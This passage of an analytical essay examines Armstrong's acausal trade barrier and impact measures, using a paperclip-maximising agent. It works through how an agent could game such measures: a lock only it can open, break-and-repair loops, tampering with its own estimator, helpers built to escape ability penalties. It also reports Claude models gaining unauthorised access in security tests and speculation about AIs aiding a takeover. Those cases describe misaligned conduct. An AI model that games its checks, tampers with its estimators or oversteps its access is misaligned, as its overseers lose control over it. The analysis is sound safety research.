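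Armstrong required that all the realistic worlds together be much more probable than all the simulated ones, and that ordinary events not shift the ratio much. He also recommended capping U at a level the agent can approach fairly easily. Otherwise a simulator could overcome any discount by promising more. In the example, an offer of 1,000 paperclips would be worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5, and Clippy would accept. If its utility stopped rising at 50 paperclips, no offer could be worth more than 0.25 (own arithmetic).

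This limit works poorly with the barrier because utility with a ceiling isn't additive. If other people have already made 50 paperclips, Clippy can't have any impact. The easier the ceiling is to reach, the more often this happens.

The loss from the remedy depends on whether the agent is really in a simulation. Suppose nine in ten agents in Clippy's position are in simulations that give 10 paperclips for cooperation. Those that cooperate get 9 on average, and those that refuse get 1 (own arithmetic). If the designers are inside the simulation too, they bear the loss along with their AI.

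Armstrong's method is also difficult to apply in practice, because it requires a designer who can write down the agent's utility function or its prior probabilities. Developers train today's language models on large amounts of data and don't directly set the probability that a model assigns to being in a simulation. Telling the model to assume it isn't in one may not help, because the simulators can give their copies the same instruction.

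### How seriously to take distant partners

The loophole matters in practice only if someone would run such simulations. Davidson thinks a trader would choose to simulate our period in particular, because it comes just before civilisation becomes able to lock in deals. A simulation would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. He argues that people who simulate history for entertainment or research could sell this information to traders.

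A critic in the same discussion said the title was too confident. The critic argued that every existing formal decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can derive acausal trade from one. Even if such trade makes sense, the critic added, the simulators may not believe in it, or we may have nothing they want. Davidson answered that he wasn't very sure either, but that several leading theories seem to allow such trade and only some powerful agents need to follow one of them.

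The critic also raised the problem of free riders. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each would have to study a sample and use statistics to decide how to treat the rest. A civilisation outside the sample could then benefit without contributing. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times, and each could reward only those it sees rewarding others. His arithmetic is right as an average, but it doesn't show that civilisations would arrive at this arrangement, and he left that question open.

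The average may also be wrong for a particular agent. Armstrong says in *Acausal trade* that simulating unusual agents isn't very informative. So an AI with an eccentric goal and a rare design might reasonably assign a low probability to being in a simulation, even if Davidson is right about the period as a whole.

Researchers who study AI training have begun to mention similar incentives, but only in passing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) is about AIs that pursue reward, or continued use by their developers, for its own sake. A footnote suggests, as speculation, that some of them might help a future AI take over because they expect it to reward them afterwards. It also credits Joe Carlsmith with a variant in which an AI that cares only about the short term believes it is already in a simulation run by such a future AI. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*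 (2026) adds that these AIs might respond to "remote incentives" from people or AIs that never infiltrate the project. Neither reports an experiment. The barrier wouldn't help with a reward of this kind, because the future AI would know which earlier AIs had existed and what they had done.

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes shifting an AI's beliefs in the opposite direction from Armstrong, by training it to believe that reality is a simulation in which someone is always watching and misconduct has consequences. He takes the idea from forensic psychology, where he says such internalised beliefs reduce antisocial behaviour among psychopaths. The proposal is untested. It would also lose the protection that r(w) offers, because an AI convinced that it lives in a simulation has a reason to wonder who its simulators are and what they want, and its answer might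 differ from the one in its training.

Both proposals assume that an AI acts on what it concludes about its surroundings. An assessment published by Anthropic in September 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after the testers had told them they were in a simulation. One model kept asserting in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

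These incidents are relevant to r(w), which is only as reliable as the agent's judgement of which worlds are realistic. Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing the task. It also withdrew its first account of the incidents, because that account had relied on what the models said they believed. The incidents aren't evidence of trade, since no simulator had offered these models anything.

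## Manipulating what counts as one's own impact

Clippy can also inflate its own-impact utility alone, by finding acts that raise its measured impact without adding paperclips to the world. How many such acts it finds depends on how the designer measures impact.

### One factory and three measures

Suppose a factory makes 100 paperclips a year without Clippy's help. A designer could measure Clippy's impact on a year's production in any of these ways:

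- Output credit is the number of paperclips from factories that Clippy runs.
- The never-on difference is the year's total minus the total if Clippy had never run. This is Armstrong's p′.
- The rolling difference is the year's total minus the total if Clippy had stopped acting on 1 January of that year.

Clippy starts work on 2 January. It can build a second factory of the same size, which would keep running without it. It can seize the first factory, whose old staff would return if Clippy stopped. It can fit the first factory's machines with a lock that only Clippy can open each morning. Or it can break the machines and repair them a year later. The table gives the figures for the first and second years (own arithmetic):

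| What Clippy does | Paperclips | Output credit | Never-on difference | Rolling difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a second factory | 200, 200 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 0 |
| Seizes the first factory | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fits the lock | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Breaks the machines, then repairs them | 0, 100 | 0, 0 | −100, 0 | −100, 100 |

If an agent gets credit for a factory's output, seizing a factory is worth as much to it as building one and probably takes fewer resources. In the comments on *Acausal trade barriers*, Transfuturist raised an extreme version in which the agent replaces everyone else who makes the valued item with its own subagents.

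The rolling difference rewards Clippy for fitting the lock. Fitting it changes nothing in the first year. From the second year on, the machines would stay shut if Clippy stopped on 1 January, so Clippy gets credit for everything the factory was already making. Over ten years, Clippy gets 900 for the lock. It gets only 100 for a second factory that runs by itself, all in the first year, but 1,000 for one that can't run without Clippy (own arithmetic).

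Under the never-on difference, Clippy gains only by building a factory. Whatever it does to the first factory's machines, they keep running in the never-on world, because Clippy was never turned on there.

The rolling difference is better at blocking trade, however. A partner that can tell whether X happened can get around the never-on difference by withholding its paperclips if Clippy never ran. The rolling difference instead compares the actual world with one where Clippy ran and then stopped. This partner makes its ten paperclips in both worlds, so the deal is again worth nothing to Clippy. Only a partner that can tell whether Clippy is still running can get around the rolling difference.

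A designer who likes this feature can remove the reward for fitting the lock by scoring each act on everything that follows from it. Let Φ(s) be the number of paperclips made over the whole ten years if Clippy stopped acting in situation s. An act that changes the situation from s to s′ scores Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Fitting the lock on the first day lowers Φ from 1,000 to 0, for a score of −1,000. Opening the lock every morning earns this back at 100 a year, so Clippy's total score after ten years is zero.

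The scores for a whole series of acts add up as follows:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only Φₙ and Φ₀. Φₙ is the number of paperclips actually made, and Φ₀ is the number there would have been if Clippy had stopped as soon as it started, which is nearly the same as if it had never been turned on. So once the rolling difference counts all the consequences of Clippy's acts, its total is about the same as the never-on difference, but spread over many steps (own working).

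### Why breaking and repairing can pay

Suppose the designer counts only positive impact, so every negative number in the table becomes zero. She might do this because she thinks of the score as a bonus, or because she doesn't want to discourage the agent from trying things. Under the rolling difference, breaking the machines now scores zero and repairing them scores 100. Clippy can therefore earn 100 every two years by alternating between the two, which halves the factory's production.

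Scoring each act on all its consequences makes this worse. Breaking the machines on the first day lowers Φ from 1,000 to 0, but that loss now counts as zero, and repairing them the next day scores almost 1,000. Thirty rounds of breaking and repairing in the first month would score nearly 30,000, although the factory will make fewer than 1,000 paperclips in its life (own arithmetic).

People who train machines with rewards ran into this problem in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and gave it extra reward for getting closer. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward while moving towards the goal and lost none while moving away.

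In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which extra rewards avoid this. They considered Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and what happens next depends only on its current state and action. A designer can assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward at every step. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Such rewards never change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of extra reward may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

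Without discounting, a loop that returns to its starting state changes the potential by zero in total, so the agent gains nothing by going round it. Rewarding the cyclist for approaching and penalizing him equally for retreating would have had this form. Rewarding only the approach does not, and neither does rewarding repairs without penalizing damage.

The point about loops also applies to Clippy, although the theorem is about terms added to an existing reward and Clippy's impact is its whole goal. Armstrong's subtraction can change Clippy's best policy only because Stapley predicts what Clippy will do, and a Markov decision process has no such predictor.

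Counting only positive impact is safer with the never-on difference, where breaking and repairing earns nothing in either year. But a small loophole remains if the designer discards negative differences year by year. Clippy could hide half the factory's wire in the first year and return it in the second. The factory would make 50 paperclips and then 150, for differences of −50 and 50. Clippy would then earn 50 for moving production to the second year (own arithmetic). The designer can close the loophole by adding up all the years before discarding anything.

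### What follows from an event

The never-on difference handles the factory example best, but it also has difficulties. Armstrong defines impact by an event, the signal, rather than by the agent's identity, which works well when Clippy changes over time. If the developers upgrade Clippy or it rewrites half its own code, nobody has to decide whether the result is still Clippy, because everything that followed from the signal counts as impact.

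If an AI's impact is everything that follows its deployment, it includes other people's reactions to the AI's existence. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a world where nobody deployed the agent differs from one where the agent is present and does nothing, because its presence alone can influence others. If a rival hears that Clippy is running and closes a plant that made 100 paperclips a year, Clippy's impact starts at −100 paperclips a year before it has done anything.

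This doesn't distort Clippy's choices if the rival will close the plant whatever Clippy does, because the −100 is then the same for every option. But it makes the measure harder to interpret for anyone who wants to know what Clippy's decisions achieved. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box. The box is meant to hide whether the AI is on, not to stop it from acting, so that any visible effect comes from the AI's decisions rather than its existence. Such a box would also help the barrier, because it hides X from nearby partners.

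### When the developers press the button again

A more serious problem is what the developers might do if X fails. Armstrong described two possibilities in a March 2015 post, *Humans get different counterfactuals*. The developers may conclude from such an unlikely failure that their whole understanding of the world is wrong, and behave strangely, or they may feel embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway.

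If they turn it on a day later, the world where Clippy was never turned on contains an AI almost identical to Clippy. The second factory would otherwise have raised Clippy's impact by 1,000 over ten years. But the replacement would build the same factory one day late, so Clippy's impact is only one day's production, or about 0.27 of a paperclip (own arithmetic).

The problem is that the impacts of Clippy's options no longer shrink in proportion, which can change the option it prefers. A small number alone wouldn't matter, since Clippy would still prefer 0.27 to 0. Suppose Clippy has 100 days and can either turn a stock of wire into 500 paperclips at once or make one paperclip a day. If Clippy is an FDT agent, it expects the replacement to reason as it does. If Clippy uses the wire, so would the replacement, and the impact is 500 − 500 = 0. If Clippy makes one a day, it ends with 100 and the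 replacement would have ended with 99, so the impact is 1. Clippy therefore makes 100 paperclips when it could have made 500 (own arithmetic). A CDT agent would use the wire, because it would treat the replacement's 500 as fixed and calculate an impact of −400 for making one a day.

The barrier also becomes weaker. In Armstrong's game, defecting is worth 1 because Clippy makes a paperclip that nobody would otherwise have made. If there is a 99% chance that a replacement would have made it, defecting is worth only 0.01. A partner could offer ten paperclips and withhold them if it notices that the original Clippy never ran. To deter defection, the partner needs a more than 10% chance of noticing in the first case, but only a more than 0.1% chance in the second (own arithmetic).

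Armstrong's solution is to send the signal through two stages. The first, Y, lets the signal through 99% of the time. The second, X, almost never fails. The developers can't tell which stage blocked a signal, so if the AI doesn't start, they will assume Y blocked it. If X fails once in a million times, they will be right in 99.99% of cases. The AI still calculates its baseline from failures of X, but in those worlds people behave as they would after an ordinary failure of Y.

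A one-in-a-hundred failure is common enough that people can plan for it, by committing in advance to leave the AI off or by insuring themselves against the loss. The method depends on their keeping to that plan. In one case out of a hundred, a company that has spent a great deal on an AI would have to abandon it, or at least delay it for a long time, for the sake of a comparison that matters only to the AI. The company also couldn't easily bind its competitors, who might soon build something similar.

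The small number can be accurate and still steer Clippy away from the 500 paperclips. If someone else would have done the same work a day later, Clippy's existence made little difference. The number is then a reasonable measure of Clippy's importance, but the designer is using it to steer Clippy.

### Tampering with the estimate

Nobody can observe the world in which the agent was never turned on, so something has to estimate it. The agent may be able to change that estimate even if it can't change that world.

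Armstrong and Levinstein consider this risk for their low-impact AI, which calculates its penalty using its own probability module. One argument is that the AI would leave the module alone, because an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to have a low impact too. They don't find this fully reassuring. They think the estimate must be defined abstractly, not as "the output of that box over there", because an AI can alter a box. They also worry about less obvious routes, such as changing how the AI processes information before it reaches the module.

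In the factory example, suppose Clippy can change the estimator so that it reports 0 paperclips in the never-on world instead of the correct 100. If Clippy's goal refers to the estimator's output, changing the estimator earns 100 − 0 = 100, as much as building a second factory. Making it report minus a million would earn far more than any factory could. If the goal refers to the number of paperclips there would really have been, Clippy judges the plan with its current estimator, expects 100 paperclips in both worlds, and earns 0 from the plan (own arithmetic).

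The safer design is difficult to achieve by training. A developer who trains an AI with rewards has to use a program to compute the never-on term. Training will reinforce any behavior that lowers the program's output, whether or not the never-on world would have had fewer paperclips.

Even an honest estimator has difficulty once Clippy has been running for a while, because all of Clippy's memories and measurements come from a world where X happened. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that estimates probabilities without acting on the world, notes that if a hypothetical situation contradicts the AI's data outright, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. Clippy should therefore estimate the never-on world from what was known before the signal, plus any later information that its own existence could not have affected.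 Someone has to decide which information that is, and a mistake would give Clippy credit for events it had nothing to do with.

### Sharing the credit

The never-on difference can also misstate impact when several agents produce a result together. Suppose an idle factory will make 100 paperclips if at least one of two AIs restarts it. If both restart it, each has an impact of zero, because the other would have restarted it anyway. If the factory instead needs both AIs to restart it, each has an impact of 100, so their impacts add up to 200 paperclips even though the factory makes only 100.

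In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that even if an act harms nobody, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

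Agents that reason alike can make serious mistakes here. Suppose each of the two AIs must give up one paperclip of its own production to restart the factory, and both use FDT and value their own impact on the total. Each has an impact of −1 if their policy is to restart the factory and 0 if their policy is to leave it idle, so they leave it idle, and the world has 98 fewer paperclips. Independent coin tosses would help, but even their best random policy leaves the factory idle about a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

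Double counting causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the two AIs can make 100 paperclips by working together or 60 each by working alone. Each has an impact of 100 if they work together and 60 if they don't, so they work together and make 100 paperclips instead of 120.

Parfit's advice suggests treating the two AIs as a group, with one event that turns on both. Each would then get credit for the group's whole impact, and both mistakes would disappear. But a shared event would also remove the barrier to cooperation. If one event turned on both Clippy and Stapley, neither would run in the never-on world, so Stapley's ten paperclips would count towards Clippy's impact and Clippy would cooperate.

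Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide the credit without treating the group as one agent. Each agent gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the agents could join. If either AI can restart the factory at no cost, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 50. If the factory needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each still gets 50. The shares always add up to the total, which is the main argument for using them.

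Shares of credit are less convincing as something for an agent to maximise. In another of Parfit's cases, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You can be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. You should obviously go elsewhere, since 110 people then survive. But someone maximising her share of the rescue would stay, because she would count 25 lives for staying and only ten for leaving. Shapley values lead to the same mistake, because they credit each of the five possible rescuers with 20 lives if you stay, which is still more than ten.

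The table compares the measures on all three cases. Each cell gives the value to one agent of the first option and then of the second (own arithmetic):

| Choice | Total | Never-on difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restart the factory, or neither does | 98 or 0 | −1 or 0 | 49 or 0 |
| Work together, or alone | 100 or 120 | 100 or 60 | 50 or 60 |
| Stay on the platform, or go elsewhere | 100 or 110 | 0 or 10 | 20 or 10 |

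Maximizing the never-on difference leads to the better option only in the third case, and maximizing Shapley value does so only in the first two. Parfit's case differs from the others because the fifth rescuer's behaviour depends on what you physically do, and she isn't making the same decision as you.

Shapley values would still block cooperation with a partner that can't see X. Stapley's ten paperclips arrive whether or not Clippy has joined, so Clippy adds nothing by cooperating. If Stapley notices Clippy's absence with probability d, Clippy is credited with 5d paperclips instead of 10d, because it shares the credit with Stapley. Clippy then cooperates only if d is above 0.2, twice the earlier threshold (own arithmetic). The drawback of Shapley values is that someone must estimate what would have happened for every combination of agents. For 20 agents there are more than a million combinations,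 and for acausal trade nobody has a list of the agents.

### Baselines in work on side effects

Researchers have tested baselines mostly in low-impact agents, which are penalized for moving the world away from the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time.

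The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk past. Under most of the penalties tested, an agent using this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It is the closest of the three to Armstrong's never-on world. But it can lead the agent to undo its own work in a second grid world, where a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent gets a reward for removing it. With several of the penalties, the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The vase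 breaks in the baseline, so these penalties counted an intact vase as a side effect.

The third baseline assumes that the agent acted as it did until now and then did nothing for one step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it to remove offsetting, and it did so in experiments by Krakovna and colleagues. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

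Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that this can also remove an agent's reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. An agent on its way to a shop opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so it has no reason to go back. They recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done so that it won't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward gives the agent a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and they regard offsetting as unsolved.

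The choice between baselines is clearer for an agent that wants a large impact. Clippy has no reason to offset its work, because returning to the never-on world would reduce its impact to zero. The main weakness of that baseline in research on side effects therefore doesn't affect p′. But p′ is affected by the weakness of the step-by-step baseline, which is that the agent's earlier acts become part of the baseline. Once the agent has opened the door, the vase breaks by default, and once Clippy has fitted the lock, the factory is closed by default. This can happen without bad intent. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

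Baselines can also differ in how they treat luck. Armstrong and Levinstein want to compare probabilities. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, they don't want to count the election as the AI's impact, because any small event could have swung it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prefer to compare with one specific course of events. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave him alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others. An average over both doesn't capture this. The choice matters less for an agent with additive own-impact utility, because luck it can't influence adds the same amount to each of its options.

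All these baselines leave open who is responsible for what other people do. Suppose an agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it. Compared with a world where the agent did nothing, the broken vase counts as the agent's effect. An agent penalized for such effects has a reason to stop people from acting freely, and researchers call such an agent clingy. If the designer instead exempts what people choose to do from the penalty, the agent can avoid it by persuading or threatening someone else into doing the damage.

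An agent with own-impact utility has an incentive to get credit for what others do. Under Armstrong's formula, Clippy can persuade the owner of the first factory to work nights and count the extra paperclips as its own, whether or not its arguments were honest. If the designer excludes other people's choices, Clippy loses that incentive but gains one to displace other producers. Suppose Clippy's new factory makes 100 paperclips a year and drives the old one, which made the same number, out of business. The total hasn't changed, but Clippy gets credit for 100 because the owner chose to close (own arithmetic). *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on agents that change little, concludes that even defining low impact raises many problems, and warns against assuming the hard part away. Deciding which of other people's actions count as the agent's impact raises similar problems, and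 it becomes harder when the agent has created those others.

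## Subagents, copies and false identities

An AI can gain subagents by creating agents to work for it or by taking over existing ones. In the comments on *Acausal trade barriers*, Transfuturist worried that an agent with own-impact utility would replace all other paperclip makers with its subagents and so claim all their output as its own impact. Armstrong had told him, in a reply about an agent's death, that the comparison is with a world where the agent was never created. That reply also answers the worry about replacement.

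Suppose a rival makes 100 paperclips a year and Clippy puts a subagent in its place. Output credit counts whatever Clippy and its subagents make, while the never-on difference is Armstrong's p′ (own arithmetic):

| The subagent's yearly output | Output credit | Never-on difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 |

With output credit, Clippy would replace the rival even if production fell by ten. With p′, Clippy gains only if the subagent makes more than the rival did. It would still push the rival aside for one extra paperclip a year, but so would a Clippy with plain utility.

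The objection does hold against the rolling difference, under which Clippy got credit for a factory's existing output after fitting a lock that only Clippy could open. Clippy would also get credit for the output of every factory in the region if a guard had orders to close them all if Clippy ever stopped.

It can also hold against p′ if the designer changes the event. Suppose the developers restart Clippy after an update and redefine X as the restart. Any subagents that Clippy built earlier would keep working in the new comparison world, so their output would no longer count. But if Clippy had ordered them to stop permanently if the restart failed, the restarted Clippy would get credit for everything they make. Clippy would have a reason to give this order if it already cared about its next version's score.

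If Clippy copies itself and the copy keeps the same formula with the same X, the two work as a team, just as Clippy and Stapley would if one event turned them both on. This helps Clippy, but it may be a problem for a designer who starts a thousand copies with one signal and hopes the barrier will keep them from making deals. She would need a separate event for each copy.

### Whether Clippy would build a trader

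Clippy refuses deals with partners that can't see X, but it might build a subagent with plain utility and let the subagent trade. Suppose the subagent can make 50 paperclips, or can make 500 staples for Stapley, who makes 500 paperclips in return. The table shows what each possibility is worth to Clippy (own arithmetic):

| What the subagent does | Paperclips in the real world | Paperclips in the never-on world | p′ |
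|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Trades, and Stapley can't see X | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Trades, and Stapley notices half the time if X fails | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Trades, and Stapley always notices if X fails | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If Stapley can't see X, it also can't tell whether the subagent exists. It predicts that an AI in Clippy's position would build a trader, so it makes its 500 paperclips in both worlds. Clippy then loses 50 by letting the subagent trade. Clippy does better if it gives the subagent p′ with the same X, so it has a reason to pass the barrier on to the subagent.

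When Stapley notices X's failure more than one time in ten, the trade is worth more than 50 to Clippy. But a subagent with p′ would then trade as well, so Clippy still doesn't need one with plain utility. Clippy would build a plain subagent only for a partner that refuses to deal with any other kind, perhaps because the partner doesn't want to be asked to destroy paperclips in the never-on world.

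Subagents are more dangerous to the barrier when they act as messengers. Suppose Stapley is in the next building and can't tell whether X happened. Clippy can send a subagent to knock on Stapley's door before Stapley has to act. Nobody knocks in the never-on world, so Stapley can tell the two worlds apart. If Clippy gives up 20 paperclips to send the messenger, the trade is worth 480 paperclips instead of 0 (own arithmetic). Hiding the AI in a sealed box, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, helps only if the AI can't announce itself. No messenger can reach a partner in another universe.

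### Penalties on an agent's own abilities

Armstrong returned to subagents in February 2020 while examining low-impact agents. Designers of those agents also have to decide whose acts count as the agent's.

He concentrated on attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner and his co-authors had proposed. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, on the theory that an agent that is suddenly able to achieve many more of them has probably become more powerful. For an act a in situation s, the penalty is

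Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

The sum runs over the goals in the range. For each goal, Q(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect if it did a and then pursued only that goal. Q(s, nothing) is the reward it could expect if it did nothing for one step instead of a. The agent tries to maximize the reward from its own task minus the penalty.

Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example of a robot that moves around a floor one square at a time. Its task is to have any robot step on a blue button. The only goal used for the penalty is to have any robot step on a red button, which is eight moves from where the robot starts. This version of the penalty compares the robot with one that has done nothing since the start, and penalises it only for being able to get the red button pressed sooner.

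The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot follows a winding corridor that takes 28 moves. But it can build a second robot from parts beside it, and this helper can go straight to the blue button in nine moves. If each move of delay reduces the reward by 5% and the helper takes five moves to build, the reward is 0.49 with the helper and 0.24 without it (own arithmetic).

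The helper's walk past the red button doesn't trigger the penalty, because the penalty measures only what the first robot could do. The helper could press the red button in one move, but the first robot has programmed it not to and can no longer give it orders. To get the red button pressed, the first robot would still have to walk eight squares itself. If it had kept the power to shout "go south" to the helper, its own ability would have increased and the penalty would have applied. So the first robot has to give up some control over the helper to avoid the penalty.

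An obvious response is to also count what the helper could do, but Armstrong objects that the designer would then have to define a subagent in advance. The robot could instead have used a boulder that rolls to the blue button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes no sense, and a helper with fixed programming can't turn south either.

In this version, the helper can go anywhere except onto the red button. If it were going to press the button, the first robot's measured ability would rise, because that robot could get the button pressed just by waiting. The rule was against being able to press the button, but it now only prevents the button from being pressed.

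Even that restriction disappears in the version that looks one step ahead. The first robot programs the helper to stay still for two turns and then do anything. While the helper stays still, it doesn't affect how fast the first robot could reach the red button, so building it incurs no penalty. Afterwards the first robot does nothing for ever, which is the same behaviour the penalty compares it with, so the penalty is always zero, whatever the helper does.

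In an earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong applied the same idea to a corridor lined with devices. Any robot that touches one can teleport from then on. The penalty makes the robot zigzag to stay two moves away from the devices, but its helper walks straight to the nearest one.

Armstrong concluded that the problem doesn't depend on subagents. The penalty is based on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disabled its own steering could take the short corridor without becoming more able to reach the red button. He also described an extreme case in which the helper carries the original agent in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

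### Stronger but not weaker

Some penalties apply when an agent loses abilities. Suppose the robot is 15 moves from the red button and the helper has no legs. If the robot gives up its own legs, it incurs a penalty because it can no longer reach the button. It can avoid the penalty only if the helper would believe it and go to the red button when told to, because the two robots together could then still press the button.

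In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than such a penalty would allow, but not weaker. He would have preferred the reverse. Attainable utility preservation was meant to keep an agent from gaining power, and he thought that subagents mostly defeat this purpose. Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested in their grid worlds, formally has the same loophole. It matters less there because that penalty is meant to keep an agent able to reach many states, and subagents don't defeat that purpose.

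These results come from worked examples and algebra in which the robot knows exactly what its helper will do. Armstrong acknowledged that a penalty covering many goals would put many constraints on the helper. He expected a powerful agent to satisfy them anyway, because he had found ways around some of these penalties himself.

Turner welcomed the argument and called it the main open problem in measuring impact. He thought that researchers should be able to define an agent's own power cleanly, and that Armstrong had found a fault in a design choice. The person who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* doubted that the helper would be so free, because weakening the first robot, for example, should bring a large penalty unless the change was reversible. Armstrong replied that the helper might need no constraint after its first action.

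Another reader thought that the measure failed because it didn't distinguish subagents from people. He wrote that if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and that a robust measure may need rules as complicated as the ones people use. Turner disagreed, because he thought responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

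Turner then proposed penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task rather than at a separate range of goals. A helper could keep this penalty low only by also limiting how well the agent could do its task, which would defeat the point of building the helper. Armstrong found a gap here too. The agent can program the helper to waste one turn if the helper is finished on time. The agent would lose just as much by pausing the work, so building the helper incurs the same penalty as doing nothing.

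Others suggested comparing how events would unfold over many turns if the agent did nothing more. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong replied that this only restores the weaker restriction, under which the subagent can gain any power so long as it doesn't use it to achieve the goals in the range. A critic had also proposed a goal that would count creating a subagent as a change. Armstrong answered that this would require identifying subagents in general, which he called a "very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected was unsolvable. The critic thought it was enough to recognise the state the world was in before the subagent existed.

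The helper trick doesn't work on p′, because p′ depends on what follows from X, not on what Clippy could do. A helper's paperclips count as Clippy's impact whether or not the helper still takes orders. But the barrier leaves Clippy as ambitious as before, so a designer might add an ability penalty to restrain it. Clippy could then build a helper to make the paperclips, stay idle to avoid the penalty, and still count everything the helper made as its own impact.

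### One bidder with two names

An agent can also profit from splitting itself up when the rules treat every identity as a separate participant. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) examines this problem in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each bidder for the loss they cause to everyone else. The mechanism makes honest bidding the best strategy for bidders who use one name, but not for those who can bid under several, for example by opening a second e-mail account.

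Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give an example with two items. Call the bidders Rosa and Hugo. The pair is worth $100 to Rosa and $80 to Hugo, and neither has any use for one item alone. The last row of the table is this report's own arithmetic:

| How Hugo bids | Who gets the items | Hugo pays | Hugo's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for the pair, under his own name | Rosa | $0 | $0 |
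| $80 for one item under each of two names | Hugo | $40 | $40 |
| $100 for one item under each of two names | Hugo | $0 | $80 |

In the second row, the bids under the two names total $160, which beats Rosa's $100. Without the first name, the other bidders would have gained $100 in total, because Rosa would have outbid the second name. With it, they gain only the $80 claimed under the second name. The charge for the first name is therefore $20, and the charge for the second is the same.

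If each name bids $100, either bid alone matches Rosa's. Removing one name wouldn't leave the other bidders any better off, so neither name pays anything. Each name seems harmless because of the other, just as each of Parfit's two shooters can point out that the man would have died anyway. The seller's income falls from $80 to nothing, and the items go to the person who values them less.

Hugo could also invent a bidder and then abandon it, as Guo and Conitzer (2012) describe. Suppose Rosa still offers $100 for the pair, someone else offers $40 for the first item, and Hugo wants only the second, which is worth $20 to him. He bids $100 for the first item under one name and $60 for the second under another. Both bids win, and he owes $40 under the first name and nothing under the second. He then abandons the first name without paying and keeps the second item for free.

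Yokoo and colleagues proved that no change to the rules can fix this completely. No auction of several items can always give them to the people who value them most and also make it best for everyone to bid honestly under one name. The proof uses three situations, to which I have given numbers here:

1. Hugo wants only the first item and Ines only the second, each at $10, while Rosa would pay $12 for the pair. The items should go to Hugo and Ines. Hugo would still have won with any bid above $2, so the auction can't charge him more than about $2, or he would gain by bidding less. The same goes for Ines.
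2. Ines leaves, and Hugo now values each item at $10. He should get both. The auction can't charge him more than about $4, or he would split into two names and recreate the first situation.
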